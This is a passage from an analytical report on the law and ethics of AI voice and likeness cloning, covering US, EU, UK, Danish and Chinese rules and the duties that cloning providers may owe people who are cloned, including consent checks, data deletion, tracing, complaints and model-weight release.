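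The fixed sums matter because creators have earned almost nothing from these models. Under the bill, the Civitai user who uploaded 975 of them could owe $4.875 million if each depicted someone who hadn't consented and every subject sued. Few would sue over $5,000, but the court would have to make a losing defendant pay the winner's reasonable legal fees, which makes small cases more realistic. A platform that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 cap after 150 displays of a single video.

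None of this would apply to conduct before the bill became law, so the millions of downloads that have already happened would go unpunished.

#### Licences, minors and the dead

The bill would also limit what people can sign away. A living adult could license a replica only in writing and for at most ten years, and the licence would have to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. Minors' licences could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end at 18. Licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas would be exempt from these limits. Nobody could sell the right outright while alive, and under the committee's amendment creditors couldn't seize it.

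These rules are much stricter than any consent gate. A recording of somebody reading "I give my consent to use my voice" isn't signed and doesn't describe a use. Yet the bill wouldn't require a voice service to see a licence before making a clone. The person who publishes the clone would need one, and a customer might not learn this until they are sued.

After death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had actively used the likeness in the previous two years. The Copyright Office would keep a public directory of renewals and any initial registrations heirs chose to make. The committee's amendment made renewal easier for the estates of recording artists and actors, because having an old album or film on sale would count as use. It also lets heirs of people who died long ago register if they can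 show recent use. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could therefore control replicas of him until 2038.

A provider could check a name against the directory fairly easily. But most dead people have no estate that licenses their likeness, and their relatives would lose the right after ten years.

### Why the bill is stuck

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, in a vote that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office called unanimous (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) placed the bill among broader efforts to protect children online. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was offering to support NO FAKES, a children's safety bill and federal age checks if Congress blocked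 state AI laws.

That package hasn't passed. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had voted for the bill in June, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes his concern that the law might cover AI videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text, but objected again on 17 November. The Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, but if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to start again.

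#### Would it catch satire?

Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic sponsor, defended it on procedural grounds, answering that it had gone through hearings and committee votes with wide support and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Blackburn replied that the bill targets scams that would plainly be illegal offline. The bill would certainly cover fake endorsements, but probably not the phone scams that people fear most.

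The sponsors' best answer is that the bill excludes news reporting, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses. The Onion would very likely win a lawsuit over a video replica of a senator. The exclusions don't apply to sexually explicit replicas, so calling an explicit fake of a politician a joke would be no defense.

Most disputes would never reach a court, though, because a platform would have to decide within days whether to keep a video up. Writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. Three details in the bill's text support this worry.

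A complainant could sign a notice electronically, but the person who posted the video would have to sign a reply on paper in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. Even after a valid reply, the platform could leave the video down. If it chose to restore the video, it would have to wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about that week's debate would be too old to matter.

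A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a video wasn't a realistic replica would owe only actual damages. That limit would not apply if the platform reasonably but wrongly believed the video was satire. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the platform to remove realistic satire on request.

The bill does have a serious deterrent against abuse, since anyone who sent a notice without considering the exclusions in good faith would owe at least $25,000. This should discourage film studios and politicians with something to lose, but it would do less against an anonymous complainant abroad.

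The critics are mostly right about takedowns, and the sponsors could answer much of their criticism by extending the reasonable-belief rule to satire and letting people reply without a notary. The criticism doesn't apply to the rules on tools, which already heavily favor the toolmaker.

### American law already in force

#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee was the first state to write a rule for cloning tools. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It makes a person liable for distributing software or a service whose primary purpose or function is producing an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

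The ELVIS Act can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the tool has to be mainly for unauthorised copying, so a voice service isn't liable if most of its customers clone their own voices. On the broad reading, the main function of any cloning tool is to produce individuals' voices, so the provider is liable whenever the individual hasn't agreed. The narrow reading seems likelier, since the broad one would make a provider liable for a customer's lie that it had no way to detect. But the Act, unlike NO FAKES, doesn't include the words "specifically identified", so it could reach an undressing app. Everyone whose picture is put into such an app is an individual, and almost none of them have agreed.

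NO FAKES would leave the ELVIS Act in force. The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it would preserve claims that existed by 2 January 2025, including those against toolmakers. A stricter state rule for toolmakers written today would be less certain to survive. The broader deal to block state AI laws could have been worse for people who are cloned, depending on its wording, because some state laws cover toolmakers that NO FAKES would protect.

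#### Illinois and the voiceprint

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a provider can be liable for how it collects data, regardless of what anybody later does with a clone. The Act requires a written release to collect a voiceprint or face scan. Victims can sue without proving any loss, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company. A service that cloned the faces or voices of 10,000 Illinois residents without a release could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

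In many cloning systems the provider computes the embedding, so it can't claim that only the customer used the voice, even if the customer supplied the recording. The provider will instead argue that an embedding isn't a voiceprint because the service uses it to imitate a voice, not to identify anyone.

A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about faces in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had computed codes from the faces of people who didn't use the site but appeared in their friends' photos. The court held that these codes couldn't identify anyone, so the Illinois law didn't cover them. A stranger's voice in a cloning service looks similar, since the provider has no name to attach to it.

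But a good consent gate uses voice embeddings to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, so a provider that runs one would have trouble arguing that its embeddings can't identify people. If a user uploads a recording of the woman with the running shoes and reads the consent sentence himself, the gate refuses him, but the provider has already computed an embedding of her voice without her release. A lawyer might therefore advise a small company that a checkbox is safer than a gate. Illinois could remove this incentive by exempting embeddings that a company computes only to verify consent and deletes immediately afterwards.

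#### The case against Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America, whose testers cloned Joe Biden's voice with Speechify Studio, bases its complaint mainly on consumer-protection law. The complaint is a draft addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so no court has considered it. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law.

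The deception claim is simpler. Speechify showed customers a script to read, which suggested that it checked who was speaking, but it accepted any words. A safeguard that doesn't work can mislead customers as much as a false advertisement.

The unfairness claim is more ambitious, because it concerns people who never used the product. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The students who wrote the complaint cite $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams reported to the FTC for 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That number covers every kind of imposter scam, including text messages and emails, so it doesn't measure the harm from cloned voices, let alone those made with Speechify. Their argument that people can't avoid the injury is stronger, because anyone who speaks in public can have their voice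 cloned from a clip as short as five seconds.

The case may depend on the benefits. Voice cloning is useful, but a regulator would ask about the benefits of cloning without a working consent check, which are mostly convenience and lower costs. Speechify now verifies consent in its service for developers, so the company can hardly argue that verification is impractical.

Speechify's most likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is why people usually can't sue Facebook over a user's post. According to the complaint, however, Speechify creates content. A customer supplies a voice sample and text, but the recording of Biden telling voters to stay at home didn't exist until Speechify's model produced it.

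In a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity for user content if it materially contributes to what makes that content unlawful. A voice-cloning company such as Speechify would say that its tool is neutral and that the user wrote the fraudulent words. That defense may work for a scam script read in a stock voice, but in an impersonation the unlawful part is the stolen voice, which the company's model reproduces.

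The students also argue that Section 230 allows states to enforce laws consistent with it. That is correct, but the next sentence of the statute bars claims under inconsistent state laws, so the state still has to win the first argument. Section 230 is least likely to bar the claims about Speechify's own design and misleading script, since they don't depend on what any user said. NO FAKES would count as an intellectual property law, which Section 230 exempts, so claims under it could proceed. Courts disagree about whether the exemption also covers state publicity laws.

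The complaint also cites the ELVIS Act and digital forgery statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington. The forgery statutes punish people who make or spread forgeries with intent to deceive or harm, so they fit the scammer's conduct better than the company's.

The FTC looks like a less promising audience than a state attorney general. In 2024, it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews, and obtained an order banning the feature. It set that order aside in December 2025, reasoning that the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool unlawful. A state attorney general isn't bound by that decision and could act against Speechify now under state law.

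#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz defended his record on the Senate floor by pointing to his own deepfake law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this removal duty, which applies to sites that host what users post. X therefore has to take down such images made by Grok, but a company that only makes an undressing tool and hosts nothing has no removal duty.

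### Duties on providers elsewhere

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates toolmakers directly. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images or video have had to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The rule also covers open-source systems, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

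Marking is a duty to the audience and doesn't depend on whether the subject agreed, so a provider could mark every clone of the woman with the running shoes and comply fully. A watermark helps a platform that checks uploads, but her father can't hear one in a phone call, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove the code that adds it. NO FAKES takes nearly the opposite approach, where responsibility depends on consent, whether or not the clone is labeled.

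The nudification ban that took effect on 2 December is the strictest rule for toolmakers in this comparison. A company can break it by leaving out reasonable safety measures, even if it didn't aim its product at anyone in particular and most of its customers behave well. There is no equivalent for voices or clothed fakes.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of that gap. A recognisable recording is personal data, so whoever decides how to process it needs a lawful basis. An exemption for household activities may cover a customer who clones a friend at home for fun, but it does not cover the company that supplies the tool. The person recorded can also ask the company to erase her data. In February 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into X over the sexualised images that Grok had made from people's photos.

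The GDPR is again weak here because its strict rules on biometric data depend on the purpose of the embedding. A provider that imitates a voice without identifying anybody can argue that those rules don't apply and that it needs only an ordinary lawful basis, such as its legitimate interests balanced against the subject's. The balance should usually favor the subject when a stranger uploaded the recording, since the subject gains nothing and could be badly harmed. But regulators would have to establish that case by case, which is slow.

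#### Denmark and the United Kingdom

The Danish government proposed in 2025 to protect people's faces and voices through copyright law, with a planned start of 31 March 2026. People could demand the removal of any realistic digital imitation of themselves shared without their consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. Satire and parody would be exempt. The proposal resembles the NO FAKES rules on replicas but has no equivalent of the section on tools, so the duties would fall on platforms and people who share clones.

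The United Kingdom has no general personality right. A celebrity can sue for passing off if a fake endorsement misleads customers, as the racing driver Eddie Irvine successfully did over a doctored photo, but this protects a business reputation and is little use to private people. Equity, the performers' union, has campaigned for a personality right in statute, and the government asked for views on the idea in its consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024. In a ballot in December 2025, almost all Equity members who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better terms on AI.

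A British personality right would have to settle whether the maker of a cloning tool is responsible for the clones others make with it, a question NO FAKES resolves in the maker's favour. If the right only forbade publishing a clone, it would mainly help actors, whose clones appear in advertisements and games, and would not make phone scams any harder to commit.

#### China

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, come closest to requiring a consent gate. A provider that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. It must also verify users' real identities before they can publish anything, while several American services accept just a name or email address.

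The provider only has to prompt the user, though, and does not have to check that the user complies. A notice on the screen is apparently enough, and the user can ignore it as easily as the box at Lovo. Identity checks probably matter more than the prompt, because they make the user easier to trace afterwards. But they also require anyone making a satirical video to give the company a verified name, which in China harms free expression.

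Chinese courts have gone further when the provider made the clone. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided a case brought by a voice actress. A media company had given her audiobook recordings to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice that other companies sold. The court held that her rights in her voice covered the AI version because listeners could recognise her in it. It also held that owning the copyright in her recordings didn't give the media company permission to clone her voice. The media company and the software firm had to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The companies that had bought and resold the voice in good faith owed her no damages.

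## What do providers owe the people who are cloned, beyond what the law requires?

The woman with the running shoes has no contract with the company whose tool cloned her, and the company may not know she exists. Its customer is the person who copied her. Any duty to her therefore needs a basis other than the sale. There are four serious candidates: that she owns her likeness, that she has a right to decide what is done in her name, that the provider exposes her to a risk it could cheaply prevent, and that it profits from recordings of people like her.

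### Why a provider might owe a stranger anything

#### Her likeness as property

Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, argues that people own their likenesses as private property, so using one in a deepfake without permission is a kind of theft. On this view, if a woman hasn't consented, a fake of her eating breakfast is as illegitimate as a fake of her robbing a bank. Sturino makes an exception where the public has a vital interest, as when newspapers print the face of a wanted attacker.

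Sturino has good reasons for preferring property to privacy and defamation. The woman published her video herself, so a clone of her need not reveal anything private. If feeling invaded were enough to prove a violation, the subject of an unflattering film biography could have it banned. Defamation covers only fakes that damage a reputation, and it is hard to say whether a fake of a celebrity in bed with their own spouse does that.

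The argument for ownership is weaker. Sturino argues that because companies own fictional characters, real people should have at least as good a claim to themselves. But a common reason for giving creators rights in characters is to encourage them to invent more, and that reason doesn't apply to the face a person already has. Different people can also have similar voices. Kato's software often matched freelance actors to other actors who merely sounded like them, and it is unclear which of two such people would own the sound.

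A bigger problem is that people can sell the rights to their own likeness. Mundy (2026) notes that contestants on America's Got Talent sign away their publicity rights forever, including for media that nobody has invented yet. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that nobody should be able to buy the rights to a living person's name, likeness or voice, even from a willing seller. Interviewed by Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, she acknowledged the objection that people should be free to sell what is theirs. That objection is reasonable for a film star with an agent but much weaker for a schoolchild whose parents sign a contract with a sports agent, one of Rothman's examples. A ban on outright sale would still let people license particular uses for money.

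#### Authority over what she appears to do

*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) starts from a case by the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic fake of a woman from pictures she has posted, using technology that guarantees nobody else, including her, will ever learn of it. The fake does her no harm, yet Öhman expects most people to feel that the man has done something wrong.

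On Kirkpatrick's account, people have an interest in deciding who may act in their name. If you owe somebody £50 and intend to pay, but he forges a cheque from you for that amount, he gets only what you owed him. He still wrongs you, because the payment was yours to authorise. Cloning forges a performance in the same way. So posting a photo does not give others permission to generate new ones from it. A watermark doesn't solve the problem either, because disclosing a forgery does not make it authorised.

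This need not forbid portraits and cartoons, because Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction, in which an artist uses their own skill to interpret a person, from simulation, in which software processes the person's biometric data to manufacture a performance. The distinction matters for providers because a hosted cloning service does the simulating on its own servers, whereas a camera maker never handles the blackmailer's photograph.

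Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate with readers who see a private deepfake as an extension of a sexual fantasy. The distinction between depiction and simulation also gives awkward results in some cases. The backing singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford used only her own skill, so she merely depicted Midler, but a clone would have affected Midler in much the same way. Still, people outside philosophy also recognize the interest that Kirkpatrick describes. Kuch and colleagues cite interview research in which people feared losing control over how their voices represent them.

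Rothman (2026) reaches a similar view from the law in *Reframing Deepfakes*, which sorts deepfakes by whether the person depicted authorised them and whether they deceive the public. An unauthorised fake can damage self-determination and dignity even if it fools nobody. Rothman calls a fake "deceptively-authorized" when somebody holds legal permission for it but the person depicted never knowingly approved the use. The terms of service of X and Instagram, for instance, give those companies a licence to modify whatever users upload. A provider that relied on such a licence to clone the woman might be safe in court but would still have wronged her.

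#### Risk, and who can prevent it

A provider could reject both of those arguments and still accept that it shouldn't expose strangers to harm it can foresee and cheaply prevent. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the idea that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

The woman can do little to prevent her voice from being cloned. Rothman told Popp about being advised to remove voicemail greetings recorded in one's own voice, which is a small sacrifice, but a teacher can't avoid speaking in front of people with phones. Her father could ask callers for a code word, which is free, but he has to agree on it with her in advance and remember it when he thinks she is in jail. The provider can act earlier because it handles the sample before the clone exists.

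A rough estimate of the provider's costs is possible. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 cloning requests, an automated gate stopped 95 of 100 clones without consent, and staff needed about 49 hours to review everyone it refused. At $40 an hour, the review costs about $1,950, or $21 for each clone stopped. If a share $p$ of those clones would have led to a $5,000 loss, the review pays for itself when

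$$95\times p\times \$5{,}000>\$1{,}950,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.4\%$$

That is about one clone in 240. The estimate leaves out the cost of the software and of losing honest customers who give up, as well as humiliation and fear, which have no price. Nobody has measured $p$, but the threshold is low enough that a company relying on a tick box can't easily argue that doing more would be too expensive.

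Unlike Kirkpatrick's argument, the risk argument gives no reason to object to a clone that is certain to stay harmless. The risk argument's advantage is that courts are already familiar with it. Rothman thinks some plaintiffs may claim that a company negligently designed its whole system by failing to protect people's identities, though this litigation is at an early stage.

#### A share of the gains

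Qwen trained its speech model on more than five million hours of recordings. That much speech would cost more than $90 million at 30 cents a minute, the rate the phone app Neon paid its users for some calls. If the woman's thirty seconds were in the collection, she would earn 15 cents, which is less than it would cost to send her the money.

It would also often go to the wrong people, since a user can clone somebody whose voice was never in the training data. The argument is much stronger when a provider turns one person's recordings into a product, as Lovo allegedly did with the voices of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. If that is true, Lovo could work out what it earned from each voice, and it owes them a share. For the woman with the running shoes, the arguments from authority and risk matter far more.

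### Objections

#### Cloning gives people their voices back

Nobody in this debate seems to oppose such clones, and Kirkpatrick accepts them as long as the person gives permission. The main difficulty is that the gates refuse deaf people and people whose speech has changed through illness.

Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self*, ran focus groups and design sessions on synthetic speech with 27 participants, nearly all deaf or hard of hearing. They say some deaf people may want a clone because speaking exhausts them, and others may want one with less of a deaf accent so that strangers understand them. They insist that this choice belongs to the user, and that cloning should not serve to "correct" deaf speech. They also cite a study in which commercial speech recognisers had word error rates above 70% even for deaf speakers who were highly intelligible.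 A consent check that relies on transcribing a spoken sentence would reject nearly all of those speakers. That is a good reason to offer another way to consent, such as a signed statement or a video call with an interpreter, but not to drop the consent requirement, because these users want to clone their own voices.

#### Satire needs real faces

Kirkpatrick argues that satirists may draw politicians but not simulate them. That seems too strict, since a labelled video of a prime minister singing about the budget is a fairly ordinary joke. Rothman is more permissive, arguing that the law shouldn't bar every unauthorised deepfake, particularly when it deceives nobody and offers political commentary. The case for protecting a satirical deepfake is weakest when viewers are likely to mistake it for a real recording.

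A provider could follow Rothman's line by allowing clearly labelled satire of people who hold or seek public office, and refusing realistic audio that listeners couldn't recognise as a joke. The provider would sometimes get this wrong, and it is uncomfortable for a company to decide what counts as satire. But a satirist it refuses can still draw a cartoon, hire an impressionist or use another service.

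#### Strict checks mean more surveillance

This objection is largely right about identity documents and partly right about voice comparison. A provider can compare the two recordings, store the result and delete the embeddings, and it can ask for documents only in a dispute. The objection is harder to answer for tracing, because a provider can't trace a clip to an account without keeping some record of what its customers made.

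#### Users will switch to open-weight models

Some refused users will clone the person elsewhere. If half do, the break-even point for the review rises from one harmful clone in 240 to one in 120, and if nine in ten do, it rises to one in 24. Like any consent gate, the review therefore does more against spiteful colleagues than against professional fraudsters.

On Kirkpatrick's view, the fact that users may switch to another provider doesn't change what a provider may do. Similarly, a pharmacist who suspects that a customer will find the pills elsewhere still shouldn't hand them over.

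### The duties, stage by stage

#### Collecting recordings

A dataset licence covers what the owner of the recordings allows, but the speakers may have agreed to something much narrower. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) set out to teach a model to recognise speakers by their voices rather than their words. They took about 5,200 clips from an existing research collection and used a cloning model to replace some lines with the same words in another speaker's voice, producing about 20,000 clips. The purpose was harmless, and arguably useful. But speakers in those clips now appear to say things that somebody else said, and a licence for the collection would not show that they had agreed to that. Kuch and colleagues did better by cloning voices only with the owners' permission or from material authorised for their study.

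Old contracts cause the same trouble. Kugler (2024) argues for new ways of reading broad licences, so that companies can't use them to justify things the parties could never have imagined. According to Rothman, American courts have ruled both ways. In *Laws v. Sony*, an appeals court held that the owner of a recording could license it for a new song without asking the singer. The band No Doubt, however, could sue the games company Activision for using its digital versions of the band beyond what their contract allowed.

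Without waiting for the courts, a provider can name cloning in its consent form, list the permitted uses and set an end date. The form should also promise to delete the voice model on that date, because Rothman warns that replicas made under a licence may stay in use after it expires. This takes a page of text for new recordings, but for old collections the provider has to contact the speakers and exclude from cloning those it can't find.

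A clear form would probably have prevented the Lovo dispute, because Lehrman and Sage allege that they agreed to research use only. It might also have prevented *Vacker v. Eleven Labs*, a similar suit by voice-over actors that the parties settled in November 2025 before any court ruled on the claims.

#### Guarding and deleting them

The number of recordings a thief can steal depends on how many arrive and how long the company keeps them:

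$$\text{recordings held}=\text{recordings per day}\times\text{days kept}$$

A company that receives 1,000 recordings a day and deletes each one after a week holds 7,000. If it keeps them for two years, it holds 730,000. PatientDesk AI already deletes uploads seven days after training. If Mercor had collected interviews at a steady rate for two years and deleted each one after 30 days, the thief would have found about 4% as many interviews. That would have protected the contractors better than two years of credit monitoring. Deletion is a small burden for the company, which mainly loses material it might have wanted to use later.

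Consent recordings need special care. Speechify keeps each one as evidence, together with the speaker's full name. Most consent sentences take longer to read than the few seconds of speech cloning tools need, so an archive of these recordings is also a collection of named samples ready for cloning. A provider does need some evidence, if only to answer a subject who denies having agreed, but it could store the names separately from the recordings and delete both once the clone is gone and the time for legal claims has passed. When a subject withdraws consent, the provider also has to delete the embedding and any add-on file, or it can go on producing her voice.

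#### Checking before cloning

Providers' duty to check for consent should depend on the harm a clone can do, not on how well it reproduces the voice, so instant clones need a consent gate as much as fine-tuned ones. Speechify already has one for developers, and Hugging Face offers the code for free, so small companies don't have to design their own. A gate would at least have hindered whoever faked the principal's rant in Maryland.

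For pictures, the equivalent is a ban on sexual edits of real people, like the one X eventually announced for Grok.

#### Tracing what the tool made

European law already requires providers to mark their output as artificial. A person who has been cloned also needs to know which service made the clip, and the police may need to know which account. A provider could compute a digital fingerprint of each clip and store it with the account number and date. At 500 bytes per record, the records for a million clips a day would take up half a gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to store. ElevenLabs has a public tool that checks whether its own system produced a recording.

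To trace a clone to an account, the provider wouldn't have to keep the audio or the text, which eases some of the worry about surveillance. It could delete its records after a year and name an account holder only under a court order. Tracing seldom prevents the first clone, but it lets the provider close the account before it makes many more. It also fails in the most common scam, a phone call, because the person who was called probably didn't record it.

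#### Answering a subject who complains

Popp had heard of students in the Philadelphia area who secretly uploaded pictures of their teachers to Sora 2 to make mocking videos. Rothman thought the teachers might have a claim under Pennsylvania law. But they would have to hire lawyers and sue their own students, and other people could repost the videos in the meantime. A complaint to the provider should be much quicker.

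The form has to be open to people without an account, and somebody has to answer complaints within days. The provider can adapt its consent gate to confirm that a complainant is the person in the clone. She reads a fresh sentence, and software compares the reading with the disputed voice. If the provider has no valid consent on file, it should suspend the clone until the user who made it proves that she agreed. If it does have valid consent on file, a person should review the case first, because otherwise an actor could shut down a rival's licensed clone just by sounding similar.

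Suppose one clone in 1,000 leads to a complaint and each complaint takes an hour. A service that makes 10,000 clones a month would need only ten hours of work to handle that month's complaints. Few services come close to doing this. OpenAI gave real controls to people who had enrolled a cameo, but a teacher who had never used the app had none. The French voice actors who wanted clones of their voices removed had to take legal action. A working complaint form would have spared them that, though it would not have prevented the cloning.

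#### Paying or repairing

A provider that chose a voice and sold it should pay the person cloned what a proper licence would have cost and hand over the profit. The case is harder when a customer lied about having consent. A provider that ran a good check has done most of what anyone could ask. One that only asked the customer to tick a box knew that this proved little, and should bear part of the loss.

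One way to do this is to put a small amount from each clone into a fund. If $q$ is the share of requests without consent, $a$ the share of those that the gate lets through, $s$ the share of those clones that cause a loss, and $L$ the average loss, the amount needed per request is

$$c=q\times a\times s\times L$$

Suppose $q$ and $s$ are 1% each and $L$ is \$5,000. A tick box stops nobody, so $a$ is 100% and each request costs 50 cents. With a gate that lets through 5%, each request costs 2.5 cents. These figures are made up, but the twentyfold difference depends only on the gate, so a fund like this would reward providers for improving their checks.

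Victims now get compensation mostly through courts and settlements, which works badly for ordinary people. Rothman points out that many likeness laws set no fixed damages and others set them too low to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Victims would also find it hard to claim from a fund, because they would have to know which service made the clone. This is another reason to keep fingerprints.

The father lost the money, but his daughter was the one cloned, and she needs different help. The provider could help her with removal requests and give her a signed letter confirming that the clip is synthetic. The letter would take the provider a few minutes, and one like it would have greatly helped the principal in Maryland whose community heard a racist rant in a clone of his voice.

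### Releasing the weights

Most of these duties depend on the provider staying involved, which it can't do after publishing a model's weights. Its one major decision comes before release, and three companies have recently made that decision in different ways.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (*VibeVoice*, 2025). By then, users had posted a backup copy, and in May 2026 Microsoft's own page still linked to the weights of one version. Withdrawing the code at that point couldn't stop people from misusing the model. Microsoft has since offered voice cloning through *MAI-Voice-2*, which copies a voice from a clip of 10 to 60 seconds. Because it runs as a hosted service,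 the company can at least refuse a customer.

Kyutai, a French research laboratory, held something back from the start. Its July 2025 model copies a voice from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai did not publish the part that turns a sample into an embedding, so that people's voices would be "only cloned consensually". Users got a library of ready-made voices instead, and Kyutai (2025) invited people to donate their own. (Many of the library's voices come from research datasets, which raises the licence problem again. Donors can also stay anonymous, which makes it hard to confirm whose voice it is or to remove it later.)

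In January 2026, Kyutai took the opposite approach. Its *Text-to-speech* describes Pocket TTS, a model small enough to run on an ordinary processor, which lets users clone a voice from any audio sample on their own machine. According to a copy of Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, people must sign in and accept conditions that forbid cloning without "explicit and lawful consent", and Kyutai disclaims all liability for misuse. These steps may deter someone acting on impulse, but they don't verify that the person being cloned has consented.

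Kyutai also published a version without cloning. At one point in 2026, its Hugging Face collection, *Text-To-Speech*, showed about 35,800 downloads of the plain version and 32,600 of the one that clones. The counts may include automatic downloads, and some people may have chosen the plain version to avoid the sign-in. Even so, roughly half of the demand for a free speech model seems to have nothing to do with copying a particular person.

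Mistral, a French AI company, made the most careful choice of the three by leaving voice cloning out of its public release. The feature was valuable: *Voxtral TTS* (2026), Mistral's paper, reports that native speakers preferred its model to a commercial ElevenLabs system 68.4% of the time for multilingual voice cloning. Mistral describes a model that takes a voice prompt of 5 to 25 seconds, but *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, vLLM's guide to running the public weights, warns that cloning fails because they don't include the encoder that processes the sample. Users can still choose from built-in voices. A skilled team might be able to train a replacement encoder, but that is beyond the ability of someone like a spiteful colleague.

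One good argument for releasing everything is that Qwen3-TTS and Pocket TTS are already free, so another model of the same quality adds little risk. This applies only to models that are no better than the ones available. A model that sounds more natural or covers a new language gives impostors a new capability, and the first company to release one can't defend its decision by saying that an equivalent was already available.

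The other argument for publishing the encoder is that some people need to run or alter it themselves. Someone losing their voice to motor neurone disease may not want to send recordings to a company, and a clone that runs on their own laptop can't leak from a company's server or disappear when the company closes. Deaf researchers may need to alter a model in ways that no commercial service allows. Providers can serve many of these people by giving the encoder to hospitals, speech therapists and research groups that ask for it. Some of those copies would eventually leak, and patients without a good clinic would get the tool later than they should. If the model clones voices better than anything already free, this is still a better default than publishing the encoder, because a provider can publish it later but can't take it back.
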